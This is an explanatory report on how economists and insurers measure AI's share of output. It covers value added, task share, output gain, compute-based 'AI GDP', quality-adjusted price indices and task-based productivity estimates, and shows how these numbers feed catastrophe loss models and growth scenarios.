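# How AI growth scenarios are modelled and used in AI risk assessment

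## What "AI's share of output" means and why risk models need it

An AI growth scenario describes how an economy might develop if AI did a given amount of its work. Economists build these scenarios to study growth, wages and tax revenue. Insurers, regulators and AI safety researchers use them to estimate how much a society could lose if AI systems fail or escape human control, or if people misuse them. Both uses require a figure for how much of the economy depends on AI, usually called AI's share of output.

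"AI's share of output" can mean what AI companies add to GDP, how much work AI does, how much extra output it makes possible, or how much income its owners receive. These quantities can differ more than twentyfold for the same economy in the same year, and a loss estimate based on the wrong one will carry that error.

### Output, income and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added in an economy. A producer's value added is the value of what it sells minus the inputs it buys. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a baker's value added is the price of a birthday cake less the cost of the eggs and other ingredients. The eggs count towards the farmer's value added, so adding the farmer's and baker's sales would count them twice. This is why the combined sales of all industries exceed GDP. The distinction matters for AI because companies publish revenues.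 If a data centre rents computing time to an AI developer, which sells access to a software firm, which in turn sells a subscription, the sum of the three revenues counts the computing time three times.

Value added is also income, which BEA divides into employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is left for the owners of the business and its equipment. The labour share is the fraction that goes to workers, and its size depends on how much of the economy the measure covers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a US labour share of 60 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it covers only nonfarm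 businesses, about three quarters of GDP. A falling labour share is weak evidence about AI, since the rest goes to the owners of buildings, trucks and patents as well as computers.

Output can grow because people work longer and firms install more machines, or because the same hours and machines yield more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, isolates the second source. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output of US private nonfarm businesses grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, so TFP grew 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded). Building data centres adds to capital input, so AI raises TFP only to the extent that output grows by more than the added capital and labour account for.

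Growth also compounds, so an economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2 percent, about five at 15 percent, and under three at 30 percent. Economists often define "explosive growth" as at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate.

### Four measures of AI's share

A small, hypothetical closed economy has a GDP of 1,000, of which 600 goes to workers and 400 to owners of capital. A law firm pays staff 100 a year to review contracts, then buys an AI service that reviews the same contracts for 10. The AI company spends 4 of that 10 on electricity and 2 on its engineers, and its owners keep 4. The former reviewers find other jobs, where they produce goods worth 100 at the old prices. Running the AI and its power supply takes labour and equipment worth 10 away from other uses, so GDP rises by 90, to 1,090.

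*AI-sector value added* is the value added by the firms and activities that build and run AI, as a fraction of GDP. *AI task share* is the fraction of work tasks done with or by AI, weighted by what the economy pays for them. This fraction can be measured over all tasks or only those that people did before AI. *AI output gain* is how much higher GDP is than it would have been without AI. *AI income share* is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of AI systems and of the computers they run on.

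| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-sector value added | (10 − 4) ÷ 1,090 | 0.6% |
| AI task share, all tasks | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| AI task share, tasks done by labour before AI | 100 ÷ 600 | 17% |
| AI output gain | 1,090 ÷ 1,000 − 1 | 9% |
| AI income share | 4 ÷ 1,090 | 0.4% |

Most of the gain goes to the law firm's partners as profit, or to their clients if competition forces fees down, so both measures based on the AI company's accounts are tiny. The task share depends on the choice of weights. The table values contract review at its cost before AI, much as Korinek and colleagues weight tasks by base-period spending. Valued at the new price, review would be 10 out of 1,090, or less than 1 percent, even though the AI does the same work.

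The output gain is the most fragile of the four, because it compares the economy with one that nobody can observe. If the reviewers stay unemployed, GDP does not rise, even though the firm still delivers the same contracts and the AI still does 10 percent of the old work. The money that paid their wages goes to profits or to clients instead.

Another source of confusion is that final purchases leave out the law firm's spending on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) follows AI services through the national accounts. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription enters GDP directly, as consumption. A company's subscription for its staff is an intermediate input, like the baker's eggs, so it does not appear as a final purchase. Statisticians still count the AI company's contribution, by subtracting the 10 from the law firm's value added and crediting it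 to the AI company and the power supplier.

No official series reports AI-sector value added. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, point out that none of the product categories behind US GDP covers AI alone. They describe how a satellite account, a special tabulation consistent with the main accounts, could isolate AI; an earlier satellite account put the whole digital economy at 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, construct a measure they call "AI GDP", which was about $250 billion for the United States in 2025. They treat all AI activity as an island that imports its electricity and labour, and subtract both. Ordinary value added includes wages, so the AI company in the example contributes 4 by their definition rather than 6. Their measure is therefore similar to value added but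 gives more weight to owners' income.

Measures of AI's share also differ widely within a full economic model. Korinek and colleagues project three paths for the US economy to 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI is used for 4 percent of tasks on the modest path, yet GDP is only 1.6 percent larger than without AI. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32 percent larger and the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent. "AI's share" on that path could mean any of these numbers. None of them is AI's share of income, because the model treats AI computers and other equipment as a single kind of capital.

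A level is also easy to mistake for a growth rate. If GDP rose steadily to 32 percent above the no-AI path over four years, annual growth would be about 7 percentage points higher. In the model, however, nearly all of the gain comes after 2027, and annual growth reaches 15 percent by 2030.

### Why cheap AI can have a small share and still be critical

How AI's share changes as AI gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements. Firms need both, so when the price of one falls, they use only a little more of it. If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and firms replace the other input with the cheaper one.

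Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, set out the standard formula for two inputs, AI capital and labour. With σ for the elasticity, the ratio of AI's income to labour's income moves in proportion to

(wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1).

If the price of AI halves while wages stay the same and σ is 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as much AI per worker, so the ratio of AI income to labour income falls to 0.71 of its old value. If σ is 1, they use twice as much AI per worker and the ratio doesn't change. If σ is 2, they use four times as much and the ratio doubles. The same technical progress can therefore shrink or enlarge AI's share of income.

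Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment, which means these inputs are also complements, though only mildly. An analyst cannot swap one figure for the other, because the first is for substitution between tasks and the second is for substitution between inputs. Luduvice and Pinheiro also estimate an AI weight of about 2.4 percent, which is a parameter of their production function rather than an income share. The two are generally equal only when the elasticity is one.

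The formula also holds the division of tasks between people and AI fixed. On the extreme path of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls despite an elasticity of 0.5, because AI takes over tasks that people used to do.

Complementarity matters for risk work because it makes an input's cost a poor guide to the damage its loss would do. In a production function of this type with an elasticity below one, output falls towards zero as any single input does, however little that input costs. Contract review at 10 a year is a trivial expense for the law firm, but losing it would stop the business if no deal can close without a review and the reviewers have left.

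### Catastrophe models and the two meanings of exposure

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate losses from rare events. These models combine three components. The hazard is the set of possible events and how often each is expected to occur. Economic exposure is the value of the property and business activity that an event could damage or interrupt. Vulnerability is the fraction of that value lost in an event of a given strength.

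Suppose a coastal town has buildings worth $1 billion. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a moderate storm, which destroys 2 percent of their value, and a 1 percent chance of a severe one, which destroys 40 percent. If the two never happen in the same year, the annual loss distribution is a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million, a 1 percent chance of losing $400 million and an 89 percent chance of losing nothing. The average annual loss is 0.10 × $20 million + 0.01 × $400 million = $6 million. Two thirds of that comes from the severe storm, even though the moderate one is ten times as likely.

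Real models use a very large catalogue of simulated years instead of the two storms. Verisk, a company that sells such models, estimates the average annual insured property loss from natural catastrophes worldwide at $171 billion. Actual insured losses in 2025 were about $107 billion. That is consistent with the model, because a few extreme years pull the average above the losses in most years. A decade of low losses is therefore poor evidence that a risk is small, and AI has a much shorter loss record than storms have.

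Such a model can use an estimate of AI's share as the value exposed. Suppose the law firm's AI service fails for a month, and the firm's own value added is 300 a year. An analyst who starts from AI-sector value added would count one twelfth of 6, or 0.5, as exposed. An analyst who values the interrupted work at what staff used to charge for it would count one twelfth of 100, or about 8. If the firm can do nothing without the reviews, the exposed value is a month of its entire value added, or 25. The right figure depends on whether people can take over the work, and how fast. If thousands of firms use the same service, their losses also occur at the same time, which insurers call accumulation risk.

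AI's share of output can also affect how often incidents occur. Expected loss is frequency × value exposed × fraction lost. If AI use doubles, and both the number of incidents and the value that depends on AI double with it, expected loss quadruples. Frequency may not rise in proportion to use, since a widely used system may also be better tested. But a model that scales only the value exposed assumes, usually implicitly, that frequency stays constant.

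In cost-benefit work, AI's share of output represents the benefit that society would give up by slowing or restricting AI, and the relevant measure is the output gain. The gains that Korinek and colleagues compute do not account for catastrophic risks, which they leave out of their model and list among its caveats.

"Exposure" has a second, unrelated meaning in labour economics, where it is the fraction of work that AI could perform or assist. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) charts exposure in this sense, as a share of all tasks, across 122 countries. This report calls it task exposure, to distinguish it from economic exposure and from AI task share, which counts only what AI actually does. A law firm that has never bought an AI product may have high task exposure, because software could draft most of its documents, yet lose nothing when an AI provider goes offline. Task exposure turns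 into economic exposure as firms adopt AI, and adoption can lag far behind capability. In the middle scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. An insurer who treated that half as the value at stake in an outage would greatly overestimate it.

### Scenarios and forecasts

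A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability attached, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes what would happen to GDP if AI improved at a given speed and firms adopted it to a given extent. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's likely progress, and Anthropic reports that around 10 percent hold views in line with the extreme scenario, though this doesn't mean the scenario has a 10 percent chance of happening.

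Insurers use "scenario" more loosely. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, defines a scenario as the hypothetical event driving losses, but then assigns each one a probability of occurring within five years. Its "five-year economic loss" is the GDP lost relative to a baseline projection if the event happens. Its "expected economic loss" is that figure multiplied by the event's probability. An event that would cost $1,000 billion over five years and has a 5 percent chance of occurring in that period has an expected loss of $50 billion. In its glossary, Lloyd's also calls the expected loss "average annual loss", but the figure covers five years, so comparing it with an annual figure such as Verisk's requires dividing it by about five. "GDP at risk" normally means the loss if the event occurs, but some users weight it by probability.

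An AI growth scenario can supply the baseline for a loss calculation, and the choice of scenario then changes the estimated loss even if the shock is the same. Anthropic puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion on the modest path and $44.4 trillion on the extreme one, in 2025 prices. A shock that removes 5 percent of a year's output costs $1.7 trillion in the first case and $2.2 trillion in the second. Calculating an expected loss also requires a probability for the growth path and one for the shock, and the probability of the shock may well depend on the growth path.

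## Measuring AI's present share from spending and computing power

A growth scenario needs a starting value for AI's share. For AI-sector value added, the most direct estimate comes from Korinek and McKelvey. They take the electricity that US data centres use to run AI chips, convert it into hours of chip time, and price those hours at market rental rates. They then adjust for what AI companies charge their customers and what they buy from the rest of the economy. Their estimate for 2025 is $250 billion, or about 0.8 percent of a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion.

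### From electricity to dollars

Manufacturers publish the power rating of each AI chip, so anyone who knows the mix of chips in use can calculate hours of chip time from total electricity use. If a chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a data centre that uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours delivers a million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, that computing is worth $2 million. The electricity, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, costs $112,000, or about 6 percent of that value.

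Korinek and McKelvey do this for each type of chip, using power ratings and chip counts from databases kept by the research group Epoch AI. They put US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of more than 140 percent a year. These figures include imputed rent. For example, they count what Google would pay to rent the chips it owns.

Computing capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, capacity tripled each year, from 1.1 million in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. Dividing spending by capacity shows that the price of raw computing fell 40 percent, from about $34,000 per H100-equivalent to $20,500.

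An error in chip rents directly affects the result, while an error in the price of electricity would hardly matter because electricity was only 5 percent of the value of computing in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rate they can find for each chip and hold it constant over time. Actual rents vary a lot. Carpinelli and colleagues found cloud companies quoting between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for equivalent racks of 72 Nvidia chips.

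As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimate spending from worldwide chip sales, which gives growth of 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent, given that one covers the world and the other only the United States. Still, the two estimates for 2024 differ widely, and the growth rates are probably far too uncertain to justify the decimal places in the published figures.

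### From computing to AI GDP

AI companies use computing power for training, which creates and improves models, and for inference, which runs finished models for users. They publish very little about how they divide it between the two, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split. The table shows how they use this split to calculate AI GDP, the GDP of their imaginary AI island.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
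|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| + Revenue from AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| − Electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| − Labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| = AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Training counts as investment because a trained model keeps producing services, and national accounts treat other research and development the same way. Revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, a markup that Korinek and McKelvey infer from AI companies' gross margins. Most of the labour figure is a provisional 10 percent of the cost of inference computing. Chips and buildings add nothing to the total because the island imports them and installs them as capital, so they are subtracted as imports and added back as investment.

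Assuming an even split has little effect on the total. AI GDP would be $268 billion if inference took 70 percent of computing in 2025, and $233 billion if it took 30 percent. The markup matters more. The total would be $196 billion without any markup and $306 billion with a markup of 2. Adding back the $11 billion of wages, to match the ordinary definition of value added, gives $262 billion. All of these totals are close to or below 1 percent of GDP.

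A different boundary around what counts as AI could change the result more than any of these adjustments. Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, suggest that an official AI account would probably cover chip manufacturing, which is outside Korinek and McKelvey's island, as well as software, computer services and research. They also note a case for including data-centre construction. BEA would have to use indirect evidence, such as company filings or the number of data scientists an industry employs, to separate AI from other products. BEA's director announced in June that the bureau would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026).

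Even a perfect account of this kind would credit AI's value to the firms that produce it. Yet Bontadini and colleagues point out that a manufacturer that rents AI through the cloud is, in economic terms, using capital. Industry statistics are therefore a poor guide to which sectors depend on AI, and task-based estimates are better suited to measuring this.

### Adjusting for quality

Spending is a poor guide to how much AI people get, because a dollar buys more capability every year. Statisticians account for such changes in other products by tracking the price of a fixed set of characteristics. In the US consumer price index, the price of a computer of constant quality fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although few buyers in 2018 would have wanted a computer of 2005 quality.

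For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Developers pay per token, which is a word or part of a word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by benchmark scores, find the cheapest model in each group every month, and combine the price changes into one index. A new top group enters the index only in its second month, so that its launch does not look like a price rise.

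This index falls by 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same capability each year. Models' answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2), a 94 percent annual fall in the price per answer. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, which implies roughly 39 times as much output (2.45 × 16).

For training, they combine the threefold growth in physical computing with research showing that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. Training output therefore grew almost ninefold. The equally weighted average of the two growth rates is 2,290 percent for 2024 and 2,271 percent for 2025. Because the two rates differ so much, the type of average matters. A geometric mean would give about 1,750 percent for 2024.

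The price index is by far the most important assumption. US statistical agencies would treat a quality-adjusted fall of 20 to 30 percent a year as unusually fast, and other researchers estimate far smaller falls for AI than 94 percent. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate how price varies with capability across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. It did not fall in the last six months of that period.

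If quality-adjusted token prices fall by 40 percent, as in Zhu's index, 2.4-fold growth in spending means fourfold growth in quality-adjusted tokens. With Korinek and McKelvey's 97 percent fall, it means 85-fold growth. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level, which many customers do not use. Korinek and McKelvey also correct their index for longer answers. The same correction would eliminate the fall in Zhu's index, because 0.6 times the original price, multiplied by 2.2 for longer answers, is more than the original price. Zhu's data therefore do not establish a decline in the price per completed task.

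Both approaches also rely on benchmarks, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shrank considerably under two of three statistical treatments. Benchmarks can therefore be good enough for ranking models but unreliable for measuring the gaps between them. "Above 2,000 percent" is best read as the growth of benchmark capability at the lowest available prices, and growth in useful output could be many times lower.

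### Why the share grows more slowly than the output

AI's share of GDP depends on spending, which is price times quantity. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the quantity of inference rose 39-fold while its price fell to a sixteenth, so spending rose only about 2.4-fold. With the rest of the economy growing 5 percent in nominal terms, AI's share rises 2.3-fold (2.4 ÷ 1.05). This is still very fast, but it can't be inferred from the 2,000 percent figure. If spending had stayed flat and prices had fallen as much, quality-adjusted output could still have grown 16-fold while AI's share fell.

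Valuing AI output at past prices can greatly overstate its share of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real AI GDP, with imported inputs deducted, grew about 2,600 percent a year and reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, about the size of the whole US economy. This figure values the AI of 2025 at 2023 prices. In 2023, the same inference cost roughly 250 times as much, and people would have bought far less of it. At the prices people paid in 2025, AI GDP was $250 billion.

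Several critics think GDP already handles this correctly. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) stresses that GDP measures market transactions, and that a better product is worth more only if buyers value the improvement. Gains in AI speed and capability may be very useful up to some point and add little after that. A reader of the newsletter Import AI went further, asking what value AI could add that consumption, investment, government spending and net exports leave out.

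Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They present AI GDP as a supplement to ordinary GDP and do not think mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change headline growth materially. As an upper bound, they calculate that real GDP growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher if all the quality gains had passed into final output. They also partly answer the reader's question, because a measure based on computing includes free chatbot use, which consumers don't pay for.

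Their main argument is coherent, but it concerns a future economy. Computer chips improved enormously for decades while the semiconductor industry's share of GDP stayed modest, because chips complemented human work and the need for people limited how much the economy could use them. AI might instead replace that work, and customers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. The price might stop falling, and growth in capacity would show up in spending. The two sides have little to disagree about on AI's present share, because both accept measuring AI's place in current GDP by what people pay for it.

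### Extending the trend

The simplest way to project AI's share is to assume that recent growth continues. Let A be AI's value added and N the value added of everything else, both in current dollars, growing at yearly rates g_A and g_N. After t years,

A/N = (A₀/N₀) × [(1 + g_A) ÷ (1 + g_N)]^t, and AI's share is (A/N) ÷ (1 + A/N).

If AI's share is 0.8 percent, the ratio of AI to everything else, A₀/N₀, is 0.8 ÷ 99.2, or 0.0081. If AI grows 140 percent a year and everything else grows 5 percent, this ratio rises by a factor of 2.4 ÷ 1.05 = 2.29 each year. AI's share reaches 1.8 percent after one year, then 4.0, 8.8 and 18 percent in the next three. After five years the ratio has grown 62-fold, to 0.50, and AI's share is 0.50 ÷ 1.50, or about a third. After seven years the share would be above 70 percent.

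The arithmetic is right, but it rests on extreme assumptions. AI GDP would reach about $20 trillion in five years, slightly more than all US workers earn today, assuming labour receives 60 percent of US GDP. Customers and investors would have to supply that money while the rest of the economy kept growing as before. Total nominal GDP would rise 29 percent in the fifth year. The extrapolation therefore assumes something close to explosive growth, so it is not evidence that explosive growth is coming.

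The result also depends heavily on how long the growth lasts, and the estimates cover only two yearly increases from a tiny base.

| Yearly growth of AI's value added | AI's share after five years |
|---|---|
| 140% throughout | 33% |
| 100% throughout | 17% |
| 60% throughout | 6% |
| 140% in the first year, then halving each year | 4% |

There are good reasons to expect a slowdown. More than 40 percent of AI GDP in 2025 was training, which companies pay for in the hope of later sales and can cut quickly if investors lose confidence. Data centres also compete for scarce inputs. According to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after a long decline, and firms in parts of the country could not find construction workers. Shortages limit physical growth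 but can temporarily inflate spending, so a rising nominal share may partly reflect higher chip prices.

Trend extrapolation is useful for the next year or so, and for showing what a claim about the more distant future would require. It does not model what AI does, who buys it or how its price changes when supply grows, so it cannot show which row of the table is most likely.

### Data-centre investment and GDP growth

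Many of the best-known figures about AI and the economy are estimates of how much data-centre investment adds to GDP growth. They differ mainly because they treat imports differently. GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a US company installs $1 million of servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. Technology analysts put computer equipment at about three quarters of a data centre's cost, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, and much of that equipment is imported.

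The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, technology investment's contribution to annualised growth in the first quarter fell from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and over the nine months it made up about 20 percent of GDP growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

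The same disagreement has continued in 2026. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment equalled 50.2 percent of year-on-year growth in the second quarter, before subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated a contribution of 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter annualised growth of 2.1 percent, after subtracting imports. Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that computer and software investment and AI-related imports roughly offset each other in the third quarter. That comparison does not separate out data-centre and power-station construction, which relies much more on domestic work.

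No method isolates AI cleanly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) calculates the Federal Reserve estimate by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, it first multiplies the trade figures by the share of capital goods in imports and exports of capital and consumer goods. The total still includes accounting software, office computers and power lines that serve ordinary factories. Subtracting net imports is right for GDP, but the data support little more than a range of zero to a third of growth, depending on the quarter.

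These percentages are shares of GDP growth, not of GDP. Investment contributes to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same sum on data centres two years running, that spending would contribute nothing to growth in the second year, even though companies would by then be selling services from the first year's data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues find some sign of those services when they count value added by industry instead of spending. By that method, technology industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, about 40 percent of total growth, though these industries do much besides AI.

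### Sales through AI agents

Sales figures can exaggerate AI's share even more than investment figures do. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is sales before subtracting the cost of inputs such as rented computing.

Forecasts of "agentic commerce" count much more, because they include the full price of whatever people buy through AI agents, programs that can choose and order goods for a customer. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave The Spokesman-Review the example of a US store that buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds only roughly $500 to US GDP.

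Suppose an AI agent places the order for a $1,000 sofa. The company running the agent earns a 2 percent commission, or $20, and spends $5 on electricity and other inputs, so AI-sector value added is $15. At these rates, $1 trillion of sales through agents would add $15 billion to the AI sector, about 0.05 percent of GDP. The AI output gain could be even smaller, since most of the customers would have made their purchases anyway. An insurer might still want to know the total sales, because they indicate how much trade a failure of the agents could delay.

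## Building an estimate from the tasks AI performs

The AI output gain depends on how much work AI does and how much cheaper that work becomes, so what customers pay for AI is a poor guide to it. To estimate the gain, economists often list the tasks in every occupation and weight each one by what employers pay for it. They then estimate what fraction of the tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for them and how much it saves each time. Multiplying these numbers gives an approximate rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Depending on the inputs, this method has produced estimates from 0.7 percent over ten years to about 13 percent by 2030.

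### From savings on tasks to productivity

The list of tasks usually comes from O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do. Most estimates of what AI can do start from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the O*NET tasks by how much large language models could speed them up or take them over.

The step from single tasks to the whole economy relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that producing one unit of GDP takes x₁ performances of task 1, which cost p₁ each, x₂ performances of task 2, which cost p₂ each, and so on. The total cost is

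c = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

If p₁ falls slightly, c falls by x₁ times that amount. Firms may also rearrange production to use more of the cheaper task, but they had already chosen the cheapest mix, so a small rearrangement saves almost nothing extra. In percentage terms, c falls by task 1's share of total spending (p₁x₁ ÷ c) times the percentage fall in p₁. If wages and rents are unchanged, producing GDP 1 percent more cheaply means getting about 1 percent more from the same labour and capital, which is a 1 percent rise in TFP. Adding up all tasks gives

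TFP gain ≈ sum of (task's share of spending × percentage fall in its cost).

In the hypothetical economy with the law firm, contract review took up 10 percent of spending and AI cut its cost by 90 percent. The formula gives 10% × 90% = 9%, which matches the output gain calculated earlier.

Nobody knows the saving on each of the thousands of tasks in a real economy, so economists use averages:

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately the labour share multiplied by the fraction of labour's tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those tasks that firms do with AI, and the average saving on the tasks they do with it.

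The labour share appears because the task lists cover only work that people do. The product of the first three terms is the AI task share, measured over all tasks.

### Why estimates from one formula differ

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to AI and reached one of the lowest estimates. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs. AI can help with 20 percent of US tasks, firms will find it profitable to use for 23 percent of those within ten years, and it cuts their labour costs by 27 percent. The result also implies that labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of these tasks. The gain is then

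0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent over ten years,

or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent as the maximum, and the published version has 0.66 percent. The draft also gave a lower figure of 0.53 percent, because the available trials studied tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less where good decisions depend heavily on context.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses almost the same formula. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon sets task exposure at 40 percent instead of 20, although both numbers come from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. They scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According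 to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages of work, so a task in the middle category seemed only 50 percent automatable, which was not enough to count. Arnon counts these tasks at 70 percent, the midpoint of their range, and gives the next category a weight of 95 percent instead of 75.

With Acemoglu's other inputs, this correction alone doubles the gain to 1.4 percent. Arnon also expects the saving on labour costs to grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and the share of GDP that AI affects to grow from just under 10 percent to about 15. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.40 and the same 57 percent labour share gives 3.4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent Arnon projects for 2075. The projected gain by 2035 is only 1.5 percent, because Arnon assumes that AI will spread through workplaces much as personal computers and cloud computing did, with 40 to 50 percent of workers using each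 technology by the end of its first decade. In this projection, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades as firms run out of tasks to hand over to AI.

Acemoglu and Arnon both use the 23 percent figure from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied which tasks were worth automating with computer vision. This is a weak input because there is little reason to expect the same fraction for language models, which need much less custom equipment.

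In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD change other parts of the calculation. They assume that AI makes a task 30 percent more productive and count the whole gain towards TFP. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Acemoglu applies his 27 percent only to labour costs, which reduces it to about 15 percent of total cost. Counting the whole gain therefore doubles the estimate. This is reasonable for office equipment, but less so for capital such as patents or buildings that a firm needs regardless of how fast its staff work.

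OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) also calculate gains sector by sector in *Miracle or Myth?*, and add two effects to the direct saving. First, when a service such as accounting gets cheaper, every firm that buys it can produce more cheaply too, which raises the total gain. The second effect, Baumol's growth disease, reduces the gain because sectors where productivity grows slowly become relatively expensive and take up more of GDP, which slows average productivity growth. This effect is largest if AI mainly helps finance, software and professional services, and customers do not want much more of them.

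Their main estimates for the United States are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6 percent over a decade. A later version gives 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced by the economics blog himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. The study of G7 economies gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and United Kingdom. These figures are for growth in labour productivity, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, so comparing the upper figure with Acemoglu's 0.07 would exaggerate the disagreement.

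The fastest of these projections assumes that AI spreads like mobile phones did, and the slowest that it spreads like electricity did. Under these assumptions, the G7 study projects that between 30 and about 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core business in 2034.

### Five inputs and an adoption curve

Korinek and colleagues build the task formula into a fuller model of the US economy, in which workers can lose their jobs and firms can buy more equipment. They distinguish between a task, such as reviewing contracts, and its instances, such as reviewing one particular contract. A scenario consists mainly of five inputs. Three are the terms of the task formula: the fraction of labour's tasks that AI affects, the fraction of those tasks' instances that people or firms do with AI, and the productivity gain on each of those instances. The other two are the fraction of AI's work that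 it does without a worker, and the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance (log) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AI work done without a worker | same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
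| New labour tasks per task automated | same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *AI task share, of labour's tasks* | *1.4%* | *4%* | *12%* | *30%* |

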